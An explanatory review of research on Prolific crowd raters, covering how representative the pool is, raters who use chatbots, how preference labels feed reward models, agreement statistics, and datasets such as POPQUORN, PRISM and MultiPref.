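# Prolific raters in research on annotator disagreement and preference data

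## What Prolific raters do and how their disagreement is measured

Prolific is an online platform where researchers recruit people and pay them for short tasks, such as answering a survey, labelling a comment as offensive or harmless, or choosing the better of two chatbot answers. It is popular with researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers, mostly from NLP. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from online workers, 53 had used Prolific and 47 had used Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an older rival.

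Raters, whom many papers call annotators, are paid to label text or judge AI answers. Developers train language models partly on these judgments, so the make-up of a rater pool (the population from which a study recruits its raters) can affect how a model behaves for all its users. Prolific markets its pool to AI developers on these grounds, and its *Human feedback for responsible AI* offers them "representative human values". Only evidence can show whether paid volunteers on one website can supply such values, and the answer depends first on who signs up.

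### Recruitment and the pool

On Prolific, a researcher posts a task with its expected length and pay. People who meet the study's criteria see it in a list, and those who want the work take a place. The researcher then approves or rejects each submission, and participants are paid once their work is approved. Prolific's undated page *Get high-quality, 100% human data in minutes* gives a minimum rate of $8.00 or £6.00 an hour, but many researchers pay more.

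Researchers can choose who takes part in a study by using screening filters, and Prolific's *Don't let participant recruitment slow your research down* advertises more than 300 of them. The filters rely on what participants have told the platform about themselves, and those answers can go out of date. *Determining the Relationship Between People's Explicit and Implicit Preferences*, a trial of online health content, set quotas (fixed numbers of places for each group) by political orientation and LGBTQ+ identity, then asked participants the same questions again in the survey. Based on the new answers, the sample no longer matched the quotas, because some people had filled in the platform's questionnaire up to several years earlier. Researchers can now put extra screening questions at the start of a study, according to Prolific's *Product Updates*.

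Prolific offers representative samples, which use quotas that mirror national statistics, only for the United Kingdom and the United States. The standard version matches age, sex and ethnicity, and a political version replaces ethnicity with political affiliation. With five age brackets, five ethnic groups and two sexes, the standard version has 50 cells, which participants fill mainly on a first-come, first-served basis. If some cells stay empty, the researcher can open the places to people of another age, and sometimes of another sex or ethnicity. This makes the sample less representative, according to Prolific's *How to create a representative sample*. POPQUORN, a dataset of text ratings, drew on a representative US sample, while PRISM, a dataset of preferences between AI answers, combined representative UK and US samples with recruits from many other countries.

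The best recent count of the pool comes from outside the company, in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which lists 101,954 active workers in the United States, 53,504 in the United Kingdom and 12,785 in Canada. These three rich, largely English-speaking countries therefore have about 168,000 active workers. The number elsewhere is unclear because Prolific gives different worldwide totals, with more than 200,000 participants on one of its pages and more than 300,000 on another, undated page. Other countries would account for roughly a sixth of the pool under the first total and more than two-fifths under the second.

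Within the United States, too, the quotas leave many characteristics unmatched, including education and income. In late 2024, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*) asked the same questions about AI to 1,510 people from a Prolific representative sample and 1,099 people from Ipsos and other survey panels, which had also matched their participants to the census on education and income.

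| | Prolific | Ipsos |
|---|---|---|
| Did not finish high school | 0.7% | 10.4% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 51.4% | 38.7% |
| Hispanic | 8% | 17.7% |
| Mean politics (1 very liberal, 5 very conservative) | 2.83 | 3.14 |
| Had ever had a conversation with a robot or AI | 64% | 29% |

Pauketat and colleagues weighted both samples to the census and still found statistically significant differences on 82% of the survey's items. Background explained little of this. For moral concern about AI, 95.7% of the gap remained after accounting for age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI, so reweighting a Prolific sample would probably not close it. The survey measured attitudes, and a sample with unrepresentative attitudes to AI can still be representative in judging whether a comment is rude. Still, people with little schooling and little experience of chatbots are underrepresented in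 the pool, which is a drawback for studies that ask raters to judge chatbots. The familiarity figures have surely changed since 2024.

The makeup of Prolific's pool also changes over time. In July 2021, a blogger recommended Prolific to an audience of mostly young women as a way to earn money, and the platform's demographics became distorted (Cohen, Lempert and colleagues, 2026, *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*). The paper also cites a comparison of many platforms in which Prolific delivered better data than the survey panel Lucid but a less representative sample.

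### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rating is evidence about a person only if that person made it. Estimates of how often Prolific participants have an AI do the work range from 1% to about a third, mostly because the studies count different things.

In 2024 Stanford GSB, the university's business school, reported that nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users admitted to using language models in some of their survey work. That figure counts anyone who has ever done so, and studies that track behaviour within a single survey give lower ones. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, logged the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025 and found that about 9% had submitted text they could not have typed. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for repeated copying and pasting in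 a five-minute survey and flagged 83.7% of participants on MTurk but only four of the 50 (8%) on Prolific. When they politely asked another 50 not to use AI, they flagged nobody.

Sehgal and colleagues had better data, because 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly shared both their chat histories and their records of past studies, which the researchers matched by time. Of 712,930 submissions, 1.00% contained an answer that ChatGPT had contributed to, with no detectable rise between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% of the workers had submitted at least one such answer, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the affected submissions. The study did not count use of other chatbots, which lowers the estimate, but it selected regular ChatGPT users, which raises it.

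None of these figures is specific to rating tasks. The surveys that produced the 8% and 9% relied on written answers, which people are tempted to paste, and the 1% is an average over every kind of study on the platform. Sehgal and colleagues found that 55% of the affected submissions had AI-supplied content for subjective responses such as attitudes, preferences or evaluations, and 53% involved choices, ratings or other fixed formats. Prolific's detector for AI-written answers covers only free text, and researchers catch little themselves. They approved 99.6% of the affected submissions, including all 60 for which they had explicitly forbidden AI and then made a payment decision.

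Software that completes a whole study without a person is a separate threat. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a study funded by Prolific found likely non-human text in fewer than 1% of responses from twelve recruitment companies. The political scientist Sean Westwood objected that outsiders could not verify this because Prolific had not released its detection tool. A later independent test also found little sign of such software on Prolific. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave the same five detection tests to online respondents and to 211 people surveyed in person. Of 200 Prolific respondents, 6.0% failed at least one test, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 2.4% of people surveyed in person who did. Among MTurk respondents recruited through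 the firm CloudResearch, 41% failed.

### From a rating to a trained model

Suppose ten raters compare two chatbot answers to the same question, and six prefer answer A while four prefer answer B. Each choice is a label, and a collection of these choices is preference data. Developers use this data to train a reward model, which gives each answer a number, called its reward, that is meant to be higher for answers people like better. The reward model can then score millions of answers that no human sees, and developers use those scores to train the language model.

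The usual link between choices and rewards is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If rA and rB are the rewards of the two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

The probability depends only on the gap between the rewards. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For the ten raters, the best fit is the gap that gives A a probability of 0.6, which is rA - rB = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, a mild preference for A.

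Many datasets, however, aggregate several raters' labels into one label per item, most commonly by majority vote. Here the vote leaves a single record, "A beat B", which is the same record that a vote of ten to none would leave. The best-fitting gap is now infinite, because widening the gap always makes that record more probable. In practice, the other comparisons in the data and the decision to stop training keep the gap finite, but this item's record does not keep it near 0.41.

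Keeping all ten votes solves only part of the problem, because a 60/40 split could come from ten people who are each nearly indifferent or from two groups with strong opposing preferences. A model that assigns one reward to each answer learns a reward difference of 0.41 in both cases, so its rewards don't show whether the two groups exist.

The last step can sharpen the preference further. Developers commonly train the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty of strength β for drifting from its starting behaviour. At the theoretical optimum, training multiplies the odds of giving A rather than B by exp((rA - rB)/β). With β = 1, a model that began evenly balanced would give A 60% of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer it. Practitioners usually set β well below 1. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and the same model would give A about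 98% of the time, even if the reward model has correctly recorded that 40% of raters prefer B.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Before any of this, researchers usually report how far their raters agreed. A raw percentage of agreement misleads, because raters who guess will also agree now and then. Krippendorff's alpha, after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for this:

alpha = 1 - (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

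For ratings on a numerical scale, disagreement is typically the average squared difference between two ratings. Observed disagreement compares different people's ratings of the same item, while chance disagreement compares ratings drawn at random from the whole dataset. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement. For example, if raters score comments for offensiveness from 1 to 5, and observed disagreement is 1.42 and chance disagreement is 2.00, alpha is 1 - 0.71 = 0.29. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict, and can be negative when they disagree systematically. It can be calculated when some ratings are missing, which suits Prolific studies because each rater normally sees only a fraction of the items.

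Alpha also depends on the mix of items, so comparing it across datasets is risky. Suppose two raters sort 100 comments, agree that 92 are harmless and 2 are toxic, and disagree on the other 6. They agree 94% of the time, but alpha is only about 0.37 because, with so few toxic labels, chance alone would produce little disagreement.

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) groups the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the rater, and any of them can lower alpha. Some texts are ambiguous or lack context. Some instructions are vague, and finer scales produce more disagreement than a yes-or-no choice. Raters get tired or careless, and they also hold different views. Alpha can be low even when the raters are two researchers working on their own project. It was 0.47 when Xu and Malkin had such a pair judge how detailed survey answers were.

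The number alone cannot separate these causes, but a study's design can. Showing raters the same item twice reveals carelessness; Xu and Jurgens cite work in which raters gave inconsistent responses about a quarter of the time across four language tasks. If disagreement is concentrated on particular items, their wording may be at fault. If the same raters lean the same way across many items, a difference of view is the better explanation. A high alpha also needs checking. Xu and Malkin found that the answers they suspected of being AI-written were more alike than the rest, so raters who all consult a chatbot could well raise agreement while removing the human judgment it is supposed to measure.

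How researchers treat disagreement depends on what they think a label is. Methods in a long tradition going back to Dawid and Skene (1979) assume each item has one true label and estimate each rater's error rate against it, so a rater who consistently holds a minority view looks unreliable. Perspectivists, a newer school, keep the individual labels and try to predict how each rater would label an item. Both approaches can be reasonable. In *Web(er) of Hate*, a review of 135 hate speech datasets, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) pair small, selected groups of raters with strict guidelines that limit subjectivity, and larger, more varied crowds with guidelines that invite it. The small group suits a platform enforcing a written rule, while someone who wants to know what the public finds hateful needs the larger crowd and has to specify which public they mean.

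Researchers were studying whether raters' attitudes and demographics are related to their labels before most of the Prolific research. In 2022, Maarten Sap and colleagues reported that MTurk raters' political and racial attitudes correlated with their judgments of toxicity, including how they rated African American English. If so, a toxicity detector reflects the attitudes of the people who labeled its training data. Xu and Jurgens later reported that on less socially charged tasks, such as judging whether two words are similar, demographic traits do not consistently explain how people label, and that adding those traits to a model may improve its predictions only a little.

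## Studies in which many people rate the same texts

Researchers need several people of known background to rate the same texts in order to separate differences between people from differences between texts. Few datasets allow this. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) cites a review in which only 12 of 63 offensive-language datasets gave detailed information about the raters. The paper's own dataset, POPQUORN, has 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people, recruited through Prolific's representative US samples and paid $12 an hour.

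### POPQUORN

| Task | Raters | Items | Average responses per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate how offensive a Reddit comment is, from 1 to 5 | 262 | 1,500 | 8.7 |
| Rate how polite an email is, from 1 to 5 | 506 | 3,718 | 6.7 |
| Highlight the answer to a question in a passage | 459 | 1,000 | 4.6 |
| Rewrite an email to make it more polite | 257 | 1,429 | 1.6 |

The comments came from Ruddit, a set of 6,000 Reddit comments that already had offensiveness scores. Pei and Jurgens favoured borderline comments, where they expected raters' backgrounds to matter most, so the gaps they found may be wider than they would be in an ordinary mix of comments. Each rater scored about 50 comments. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29.

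They then ran a regression to estimate how much each trait changes a rating when the comment and the other traits stay the same. Neither gender nor education made a significant difference. Compared with Asian raters, Black raters scored the same comments 0.184 points higher, White raters 0.104 points lower, and Hispanic raters 0.405 points lower. The gap for Hispanic raters is the largest by race in the results, though Pei and Jurgens do not discuss it. Raters aged 60 to 64 scored comments 0.309 points higher than the youngest raters, and those over 65 scored 0.117 points higher.

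Education did matter for ratings of how polite emails were, where alpha was 0.43. Compared with people with a high school degree, people with a college degree rated the same email 0.145 points less polite, and people with a graduate degree rated it 0.135 points less polite. Pei and Jurgens link this to the higher social status that tends to come with education. Black raters again gave scores 0.192 points higher than Asian raters did, and every older age group gave higher scores than the youngest.

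Black raters and people over 60 gave higher numbers on both scales, rating the comments as more offensive and the emails as more polite. These groups may perceive the texts differently, or they may simply favour the upper end of a five-point scale. Both explanations would produce the same pattern, so the regression cannot distinguish between them.

The reading task has right answers, so gaps between groups of raters reflect performance rather than opinion. Pei and Jurgens scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how well the highlighted words overlapped with the official answer. People with graduate degrees scored 0.060 higher than people with high school degrees, and people aged 50 to 54 scored 0.116 higher than the youngest. Black, Hispanic and White raters scored 0.092, 0.149 and 0.062 lower, respectively, than Asian raters. Pei and Jurgens relate the racial gaps to inequalities in American education,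 but they could not test this with their survey. The score is an imperfect measure of comprehension because raters often found the right answer but highlighted too many words around it. The researchers also checked 50 imperfect answers by hand and found eight that were correct where the official answer was wrong.

In the rewriting task, other raters found the revised emails more polite, giving them an average rating of 3.6, compared with 2.8 for the originals. Pei and Jurgens say that background was associated with results on all four tasks, but they report no comparison between groups for rewriting.

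Prolific supported the study and, according to its article *Key takeaways from our study on bias in AI annotations*, chose the tasks together with the researchers. The conclusions, that raters' backgrounds matter and that Prolific raters do good work with little filtering, suit a company that sells balanced samples. However, the data are public, and other researchers have used them. For example, *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) compares two language models with the raters.

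### How solid the group differences are

The regression allows for some comments being more offensive than others, but it makes no such allowance for raters. It treats 50 ratings from one person as if they came from 50 people. If some people are generally strict and others generally lenient, the 50 ratings contain much less information about that person's group, and the published standard errors are too small. The usual correction multiplies them by

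√(1 + (m - 1) × r)

where m is the number of ratings per person and r is the correlation between one person's ratings once the differences between comments are removed. Pei and Jurgens do not report r. With m = 50 and a modest r of 0.1, standard errors grow about 2.4 times. The last column of the table applies this correction to their published results; it is a rough calculation and not a finding of the paper. The z value is the gap divided by its standard error, and by convention a gap is significant when z is beyond about 2 in either direction.

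| Comparison | Gap in points | Published z | z if r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black and Asian raters | +0.184 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| Offensiveness, White and Asian raters | -0.104 | -2.8 | -1.1 |
| Offensiveness, Hispanic and Asian raters | -0.405 | -5.2 | -2.1 |
| Offensiveness, ages 60–64 and 18–25 | +0.309 | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| Politeness, Black and Asian raters | +0.192 | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| Politeness, college and high school degree | -0.145 | -9.4 | -3.9 |

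The effect of education on politeness ratings stays significant unless r is above about 0.45. The gap in offensiveness ratings between Black and Asian raters loses significance once r passes 0.07.

The gap of 0.29 points between Black and White raters is better supported. Its z is 4.9 if the two coefficients are treated as independent, or about 2.0 after the correction. This probably understates the evidence, because both coefficients are measured against the same Asian raters, so errors in that group's average largely cancel out. Anyone with the public data could settle the matter by adding a term for each rater to the regression.

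The old Ruddit scores had a correlation of 0.66 with the average ratings of White participants but only about 0.4 with the averages of Black and of Asian participants. Pei and Jurgens infer from this that White people probably did most of the original labelling.

But averages of fewer ratings are noisier, and noise lowers correlations. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) reports 197 White and 65 non-White raters in the offensiveness task, though it mistakenly names the survey panel Lucid as the source. That makes about 6.5 ratings per comment from White raters and 2.2 from all other raters combined. Neither paper counts Black and Asian raters separately, but if the sample matched the population, Black raters supplied roughly one rating per comment and Asian raters fewer.

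By a standard formula, if a single rating has reliability a, the average of k ratings has reliability ka/(1 + (k - 1)a), and a correlation shrinks with the square root of reliability. Taking alpha as the reliability of one rating, 6.5 ratings have a reliability of 0.73 and one rating has 0.29. A correlation of 0.66 would then fall to 0.66 × √(0.29/0.73), or about 0.42, even if Black and White raters saw the comments in the same way. With two ratings per comment it would fall to 0.52. This is another rough calculation that the paper does not make, but it suggests that noise explains most of the difference and perhaps all of it. A fair comparison would sample only as many White ratings as Black ratings for each comment. POPQUORN therefore provides little evidence about who labelled Ruddit.

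### Predicting what one person will say

If background shapes ratings, knowing a rater's background should help predict that person's ratings. Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), including Pei and Jurgens, tested this in *Beyond Demographics*. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open language model, to predict the label each person gave a text, using 147,297 labels from 2,614 raters in the United States on five tasks. Two tasks used POPQUORN's offensiveness and politeness ratings. The other three were rating how intimate a tweet sounds, whether a chatbot conversation is safe, and whether a tweet is positive or negative. The paper does not report where raters for those three datasets were recruited, so only the POPQUORN tasks count here as Prolific evidence.

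Some versions of the model saw only the text. Others also saw the rater's age, gender, race and education, or an ID number that identified the rater, or both. Orlikowski and colleagues plot the scores without printing the figures, but the pattern is similar across the tasks:

| Information added to the text | Gain for raters in the training data | Gain for new raters |
|---|---|---|
| Four demographic traits | Small but consistent | Negligible |
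| Rater ID | Much larger | Negligible, as expected |
| Both | About the same as ID alone | Negligible |

An ID number cannot help the model predict ratings by people who were not in its training data. Demographic traits should help with these people if the model has learned how people of a certain age or race tend to rate, but the traits did not help.

Another explanation for the small gain for familiar raters is that a combination of traits can identify an individual. In the offensiveness data, 17 raters were White women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one was an Asian man in his fifties with a graduate degree, so these four traits identify him uniquely. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the gains from traits came mainly from people with unique combinations, with no consistent gain for people who shared a common one. Another possibility they mention is that people with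 rare combinations have had experiences that affect their ratings more strongly.

The success of the ID numbers shows that people have stable rating habits. Each person's ratings are therefore positively correlated, so the published standard errors for POPQUORN's regression are too small.

Group averages can differ reliably even when group membership says little about how an individual will rate a text. Suppose two equally large groups rate a comment, their averages differ by 0.29 points, and ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1 point. With 1,000 independent ratings from each group, the gap is more than six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Yet predicting each person's rating from their group's average gives a typical error of 1.00 points, compared with 1.01 when using the overall average. Group membership accounts for 2% of the variation.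 If ratings follow a bell curve, a random member of the higher-scoring group gives a higher rating than a random member of the other group only 58% of the time. Collecting more ratings would make the estimate of the gap more precise without reducing the variation within each group.

Which result matters depends on the purpose. A platform that applies one toxicity threshold to millions of users should care about a gap of 0.29 points, because it will move many comments across that threshold. A researcher who asks a model to answer as a Black woman in her forties needs to predict individual ratings, and the evidence that this works is poor.

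The test could miss a small effect, because the model had to pick a single point on the scale and a shift of a fraction of a point often leaves the most likely choice unchanged. For new raters in the offensiveness task, the model learned from only 183 people, of whom perhaps a quarter were not White, so it had very little data on how race affects ratings. Earlier work by Eve Fleisig, Rediet Abebe and Dan Klein (2023) found the reverse, that demographic traits improved predictions and IDs made them worse. Orlikowski and colleagues cite that result and leave open what in the data or the model might explain it.

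Raters may still fall into non-demographic groups. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) used a language model to infer raters' values from their earlier judgments, then grouped people with similar values. These groups predicted ratings far better than the same number of demographic groups. They had an advantage because they were based on the raters' own past answers, much as predictions from a rater's ID number are.

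### When ratings split into camps

Averages can also hide a split, as when half the raters choose 1 and the other half 5. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, therefore measure polarisation, which is 0 when a comment's ratings form a single peak and 1 when they form two separate peaks of equal height. They compare polarisation within a group, such as women, with polarisation within random sets of the same number of raters. If women agree with one another more than raters in a random set do, gender helps to explain the split.

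They applied this to four existing datasets on toxicity, hate speech and chatbot safety. None can be counted as evidence about Prolific raters, because the paper doesn't name any platform and one dataset is the MTurk data of Sap and colleagues. Polarisation had a statistically significant link with ethnicity in three of the datasets and with gender in two.

This finding seems to contradict Orlikowski and colleagues, although the links are mostly weak. On a scale from -1 to 1, the scores for African American raters were 0.207, 0.091 and -0.043 in the three datasets. The change of sign is hard to interpret because the paper gives two meanings for a positive score. Under the printed formula, it means that a group is more divided internally than random sets of raters, but in the accompanying explanation it means that the group disagrees with everyone else. The study therefore supports a link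 between ethnicity and polarised ratings but does not establish its direction, and it does not test whether ethnicity predicts a person's rating.

The study's advice on sample size is more useful. In the two datasets with about five raters per comment, some comments stayed polarised no matter how the researchers grouped the raters. They estimate that 20 raters per item are enough for a reasonably reliable analysis. POPQUORN has fewer than nine raters per comment.

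### Raters inside and outside the targeted group

A rater's ethnicity may matter little for most comments but a great deal for those about the rater's own ethnic group, and POPQUORN's regression averages over both. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) instead matched raters to texts. They recruited 828 people in the United States through Prolific to judge 6,822 posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. Each post contained a statement from Toxigen, a collection of machine-written text about minorities, and for most posts a language model added a made-up conversation around the statement. Three members of the targeted group (the ingroup) and three other people (the outgroup) rated each post from 1 to 5.

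The ingroup and outgroup labels differed on 27.5% of posts, but any two sets of three raters will often disagree. Suvarna and colleagues report alphas between 0.30 and 0.47 for the eight groups, and they label 40% of posts toxic. Given these figures, two random sets of three people from the same population would disagree on roughly a quarter of posts. This estimate is approximate and does not appear in the paper, but it means that the 27.5% figure is weak evidence of a difference between ingroup and outgroup.

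The direction of the disagreements is better evidence, since chance disagreements would fall about equally in both directions. Outgroup raters gave higher toxicity ratings than ingroup raters to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, and lower ratings to posts about Asian people. For posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, the errors in the two directions were more balanced. Outgroup raters therefore did not tend to overlook harm to most of these groups. The researchers asked whether a post would be toxic to the targeted group, so outgroup raters had to guess how other people would feel, and their answers may reflect mistaken guesses rather than their own views.

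Suvarna and colleagues then trained the same model on different sets of labels and tested each version on 669 posts. Accuracy was 75.2% after training on ingroup labels, 74.9% after training on a majority vote of all raters, and 72.3% after training on outgroup labels. They counted the ingroup's label as correct, which favours the model trained on ingroup labels, but that model got only two more posts right than the majority-vote model. In this dataset, including ingroup raters seems to have mattered more than excluding everyone else.

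Treating the ingroup's label as correct also assumes that its members broadly agree. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with ModelCitizens, tested this on slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed. The study recruited 21 people through the networks Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, not through Prolific. For each of three slurs, members of the group it targets judged 100 posts. When they were asked to imagine that the post's author belonged to their own group and decide whether a moderation system should report the post, alpha was between 0.17 and 0.20. Interviews suggested that raters disagreed partly because their personal histories differed, and the posts often lacked the context needed to judge what the author meant. The texts were unusually hard and the groups of raters very small, but a label based on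 three ingroup members can easily change when three others replace them.

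## Studies that collect preferences between AI answers

A preference dataset depends on who asks the questions as well as on who judges the answers, because a chatbot's answer exists only in response to a question. In PRISM, which was collected on Prolific, participants chose their own topics, so hardly any two of them rated the same answer. MultiPref also used Prolific, but four raters judged every pair of answers and none of them chose the topics.

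### PRISM

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers through Prolific in late 2023 and paid them £9 an hour for a task that took about 70 minutes. The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. The researchers ran 33 studies to recruit them. Two drew representative samples of the UK and the US, and the other 31 were smaller studies elsewhere, nearly all limited to one country so that places with many Prolific workers would not dominate the sample.

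Participants first completed a survey about their background, their use of AI, their values and what they wanted from a language model. An anonymous ID links these answers to every rating the person later gave. Of the 1,500 participants, 1,396 then held a total of 8,011 conversations with 21 models. The researchers asked each person for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community.

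Up to four randomly chosen models answered the opening message. The participant scored each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which the participant did not see. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model, which offered two answers to each further message. Participants scored 68,371 answers in total.

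In the survey, most participants agreed that answers should be factual, well written and helpful, with average importance scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They were divided on whether a model should reflect their own values (average score 54, standard deviation 26). These stated priorities were only weakly related to the reasons people later gave for choosing an answer, so surveying people about what they want from AI is a poor substitute for observing which answers they choose.

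### Who raises which topics

Kirk and colleagues used software to group the opening messages by meaning. About 70% fell into 22 topics, such as abortion, job search and recipes. They then used a regression to estimate how gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion changed the chance that a person would raise each topic, holding the type of conversation constant. Unlike the POPQUORN regression, it accounted for several conversations coming from the same person.

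About 11% of the estimated effects were significant at a threshold where chance alone would produce 1%. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ identity more often than men did, older people asked more about elections and travel, and Black participants discussed climate change less than White participants. Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. Background therefore has some influence on what people ask, but most topics drew a wide mix of people. Among small clusters of very similar messages, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would make them.

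Three participants asked the same model whether God exists, and each received the single word "yes", which they scored 71, 17 and 17. Careless use of the slider probably doesn't explain gaps that large, because when one person scored identical answers from different models, the scores typically differed by 1 point, and by 5.8 on average. That comparison somewhat overstates the slider's reliability, since a person who sees two identical answers together can easily place them at the same point.

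### Rankings that move with the sample

To rank the models, Kirk and colleagues used 6,669 opening messages from 1,246 people who had held equal numbers of each type of conversation. They compared every pair of answers to the same message, counting scores within five points of each other as a tie. The ranking is based on a hypothetical user who starts with one model and repeatedly considers a randomly chosen challenger, switching to it with a probability equal to the challenger's share of wins between the two. A model's score is the share of time this user would spend with it in the long run.

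The model rankings depended on who was sampled. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's palm-2 fell 4 places among US participants, llama-7b fell 7 among participants from Asia, and mistral-7b rose 7 among those from Africa. The rankings also changed with the subject of the conversation. The small open model zephyr-7b did well in conversations about controversies but not in unguided ones, and claude-2 showed the opposite pattern.

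The regional shifts are weak evidence of regional tastes. PRISM has 60 participants born in Asia and 118 born in Africa, 91 of them in South Africa. When the researchers drew random samples of 100 people from the whole dataset, almost any of the top ten models could rank first, because each pair of models was compared only about 14 times. Mistral-7b's rise could therefore reflect African preferences, South African preferences or the small number of people. Comparing its rise with the shifts in many random samples of the same size would help show whether the small sample explains it.

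PRISM's ranking also differed from that of Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between anonymous models. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, and zephyr-7b did significantly better. Chatbot Arena's visitors ask for more help with programming and other practical tasks, so the two rankings partly measure different skills.

Style also affected scores. With other features held constant, 100 extra characters raised an answer's score by about 2.7 points and a list raised it by 7.2, while a refusal lowered it by 9.0. A disclaimer such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" lowered it by 2.3. Together, the features the researchers tested explained only about 6% of the variation in scores. Content, personal taste and noise could account for much of the rest.

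### Letting a few people choose for everyone

In the third case study, Kirk and colleagues simulated what happens when a small group chooses one model for a whole population. In each round, they drew a group of participants, found that group's favourite model, and measured how well it suited other people. They drew groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 from the representative sample, and groups of 100 made up only of men, only of White people or only of people aged 45 and over.

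They measured welfare, meaning how well the chosen model suited people, in two ways:

- **Mean rating.** For each person, average the scores they gave the model's opening answers, then average across people. Someone who scored it 80 and 60 contributes 70.
- **Mean choice.** For each person, take the share of conversations in which they scored the model highest when it was on offer, then average across people. Someone who saw it four times and chose it once contributes 25%.

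Mean rating takes into account how strongly people feel, but it relies on a score of 70 meaning the same to everyone. Mean choice doesn't rely on that, but it ignores how strongly people feel. The two measures gave similar results.

Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited the population badly. Restricting who could choose also tended to hurt the people left out. When 100 men chose, the results for the whole US sample were worse than when 100 people from the representative sample chose. When 100 White people chose, the results were better for the whole US sample but worse for non-White people.

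Both can be true if, for example, 70% of a population is White and a change of model raises White people's average rating by 2 points and lowers everyone else's by 3. The overall average then rises by 0.7 × 2 - 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 points, and a developer who watched only that average would count the change as an improvement.

This result comes from a small sample, however. After adjusting the representative samples to match census figures more closely, the researchers had 243 people in the UK and 230 in the US, and a minority of the US participants were non-White. The typical participant had rated only 14 of the 21 models. Kirk and colleagues warn that samples this small may be unrepresentative in ways they did not measure. They also cannot tell whether groups favoured different models because their tastes differed or because they talked about different things. The simulation chose among existing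 models. Fine-tuning a model on one group's ratings would test the effect of feedback more directly.

No model came close to pleasing everyone. Even the best model for the US sample was chosen, on average, only 45% of the time when its answer was one of the four on offer. Kirk and colleagues conclude that a single model should not be expected to satisfy a whole population. That is plausible, but a model can miss a majority among four answers and still be the clear favourite against any single alternative. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, extended to four equally available answers, a model that wins 45% of contests against three equally strong rivals would beat each of them alone 71% of the time.

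### Who and what PRISM leaves out

PRISM is far more varied than early preference datasets, some of which relied on a few dozen raters. However, about 65% of its participants are White, 59% have a university degree and 48% live in the UK or the US. About 99% of the text is in English. Regional labels can also be misleading, since 94% of the participants from the Middle East were born in Israel.

The models date from 2023 and have long been superseded, so the rankings are now of historical interest. Kirk and colleagues also told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, which few people would do in normal use, though the answers still averaged 89 words. They cannot rule out that some participants gave a high score to a bad or offensive model because it would be more fun to talk to.

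A deeper difficulty is that participants' freedom makes PRISM realistic but also makes groups of raters hard to compare. Each conversation has one participant, who chose the topic, and the models were assigned at random. If Black and White participants score a model differently, the cause could be the people, their questions or the particular answers they received. Jha (2026) tried to use PRISM to compare groups of raters in *Whose Gold?* and had to drop the dataset for this reason. MultiPref, released in 2024, was better suited to this comparison.

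### MultiPref and its divided pairs

MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs of answers from six models. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair, either calling it a tie or choosing the better answer and saying whether it was slightly or significantly better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that all 189 raters came from Prolific and that the dataset's creators used education as one criterion for choosing the experts. The comparison between experts and crowdworkers is therefore between two groups of Prolific workers.

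Zhang and colleagues call a pair diverging if its raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless every rater chose a tie or only a slight preference. About 39% of MultiPref's pairs met this definition. In 11% of all its pairs, each answer had at least one rater who significantly preferred it. In HelpSteer2, a dataset whose raters came from the labelling company Scale AI, 24% of pairs diverged. The two datasets used different prompts and scales, so the gap is weak evidence about Prolific raters.

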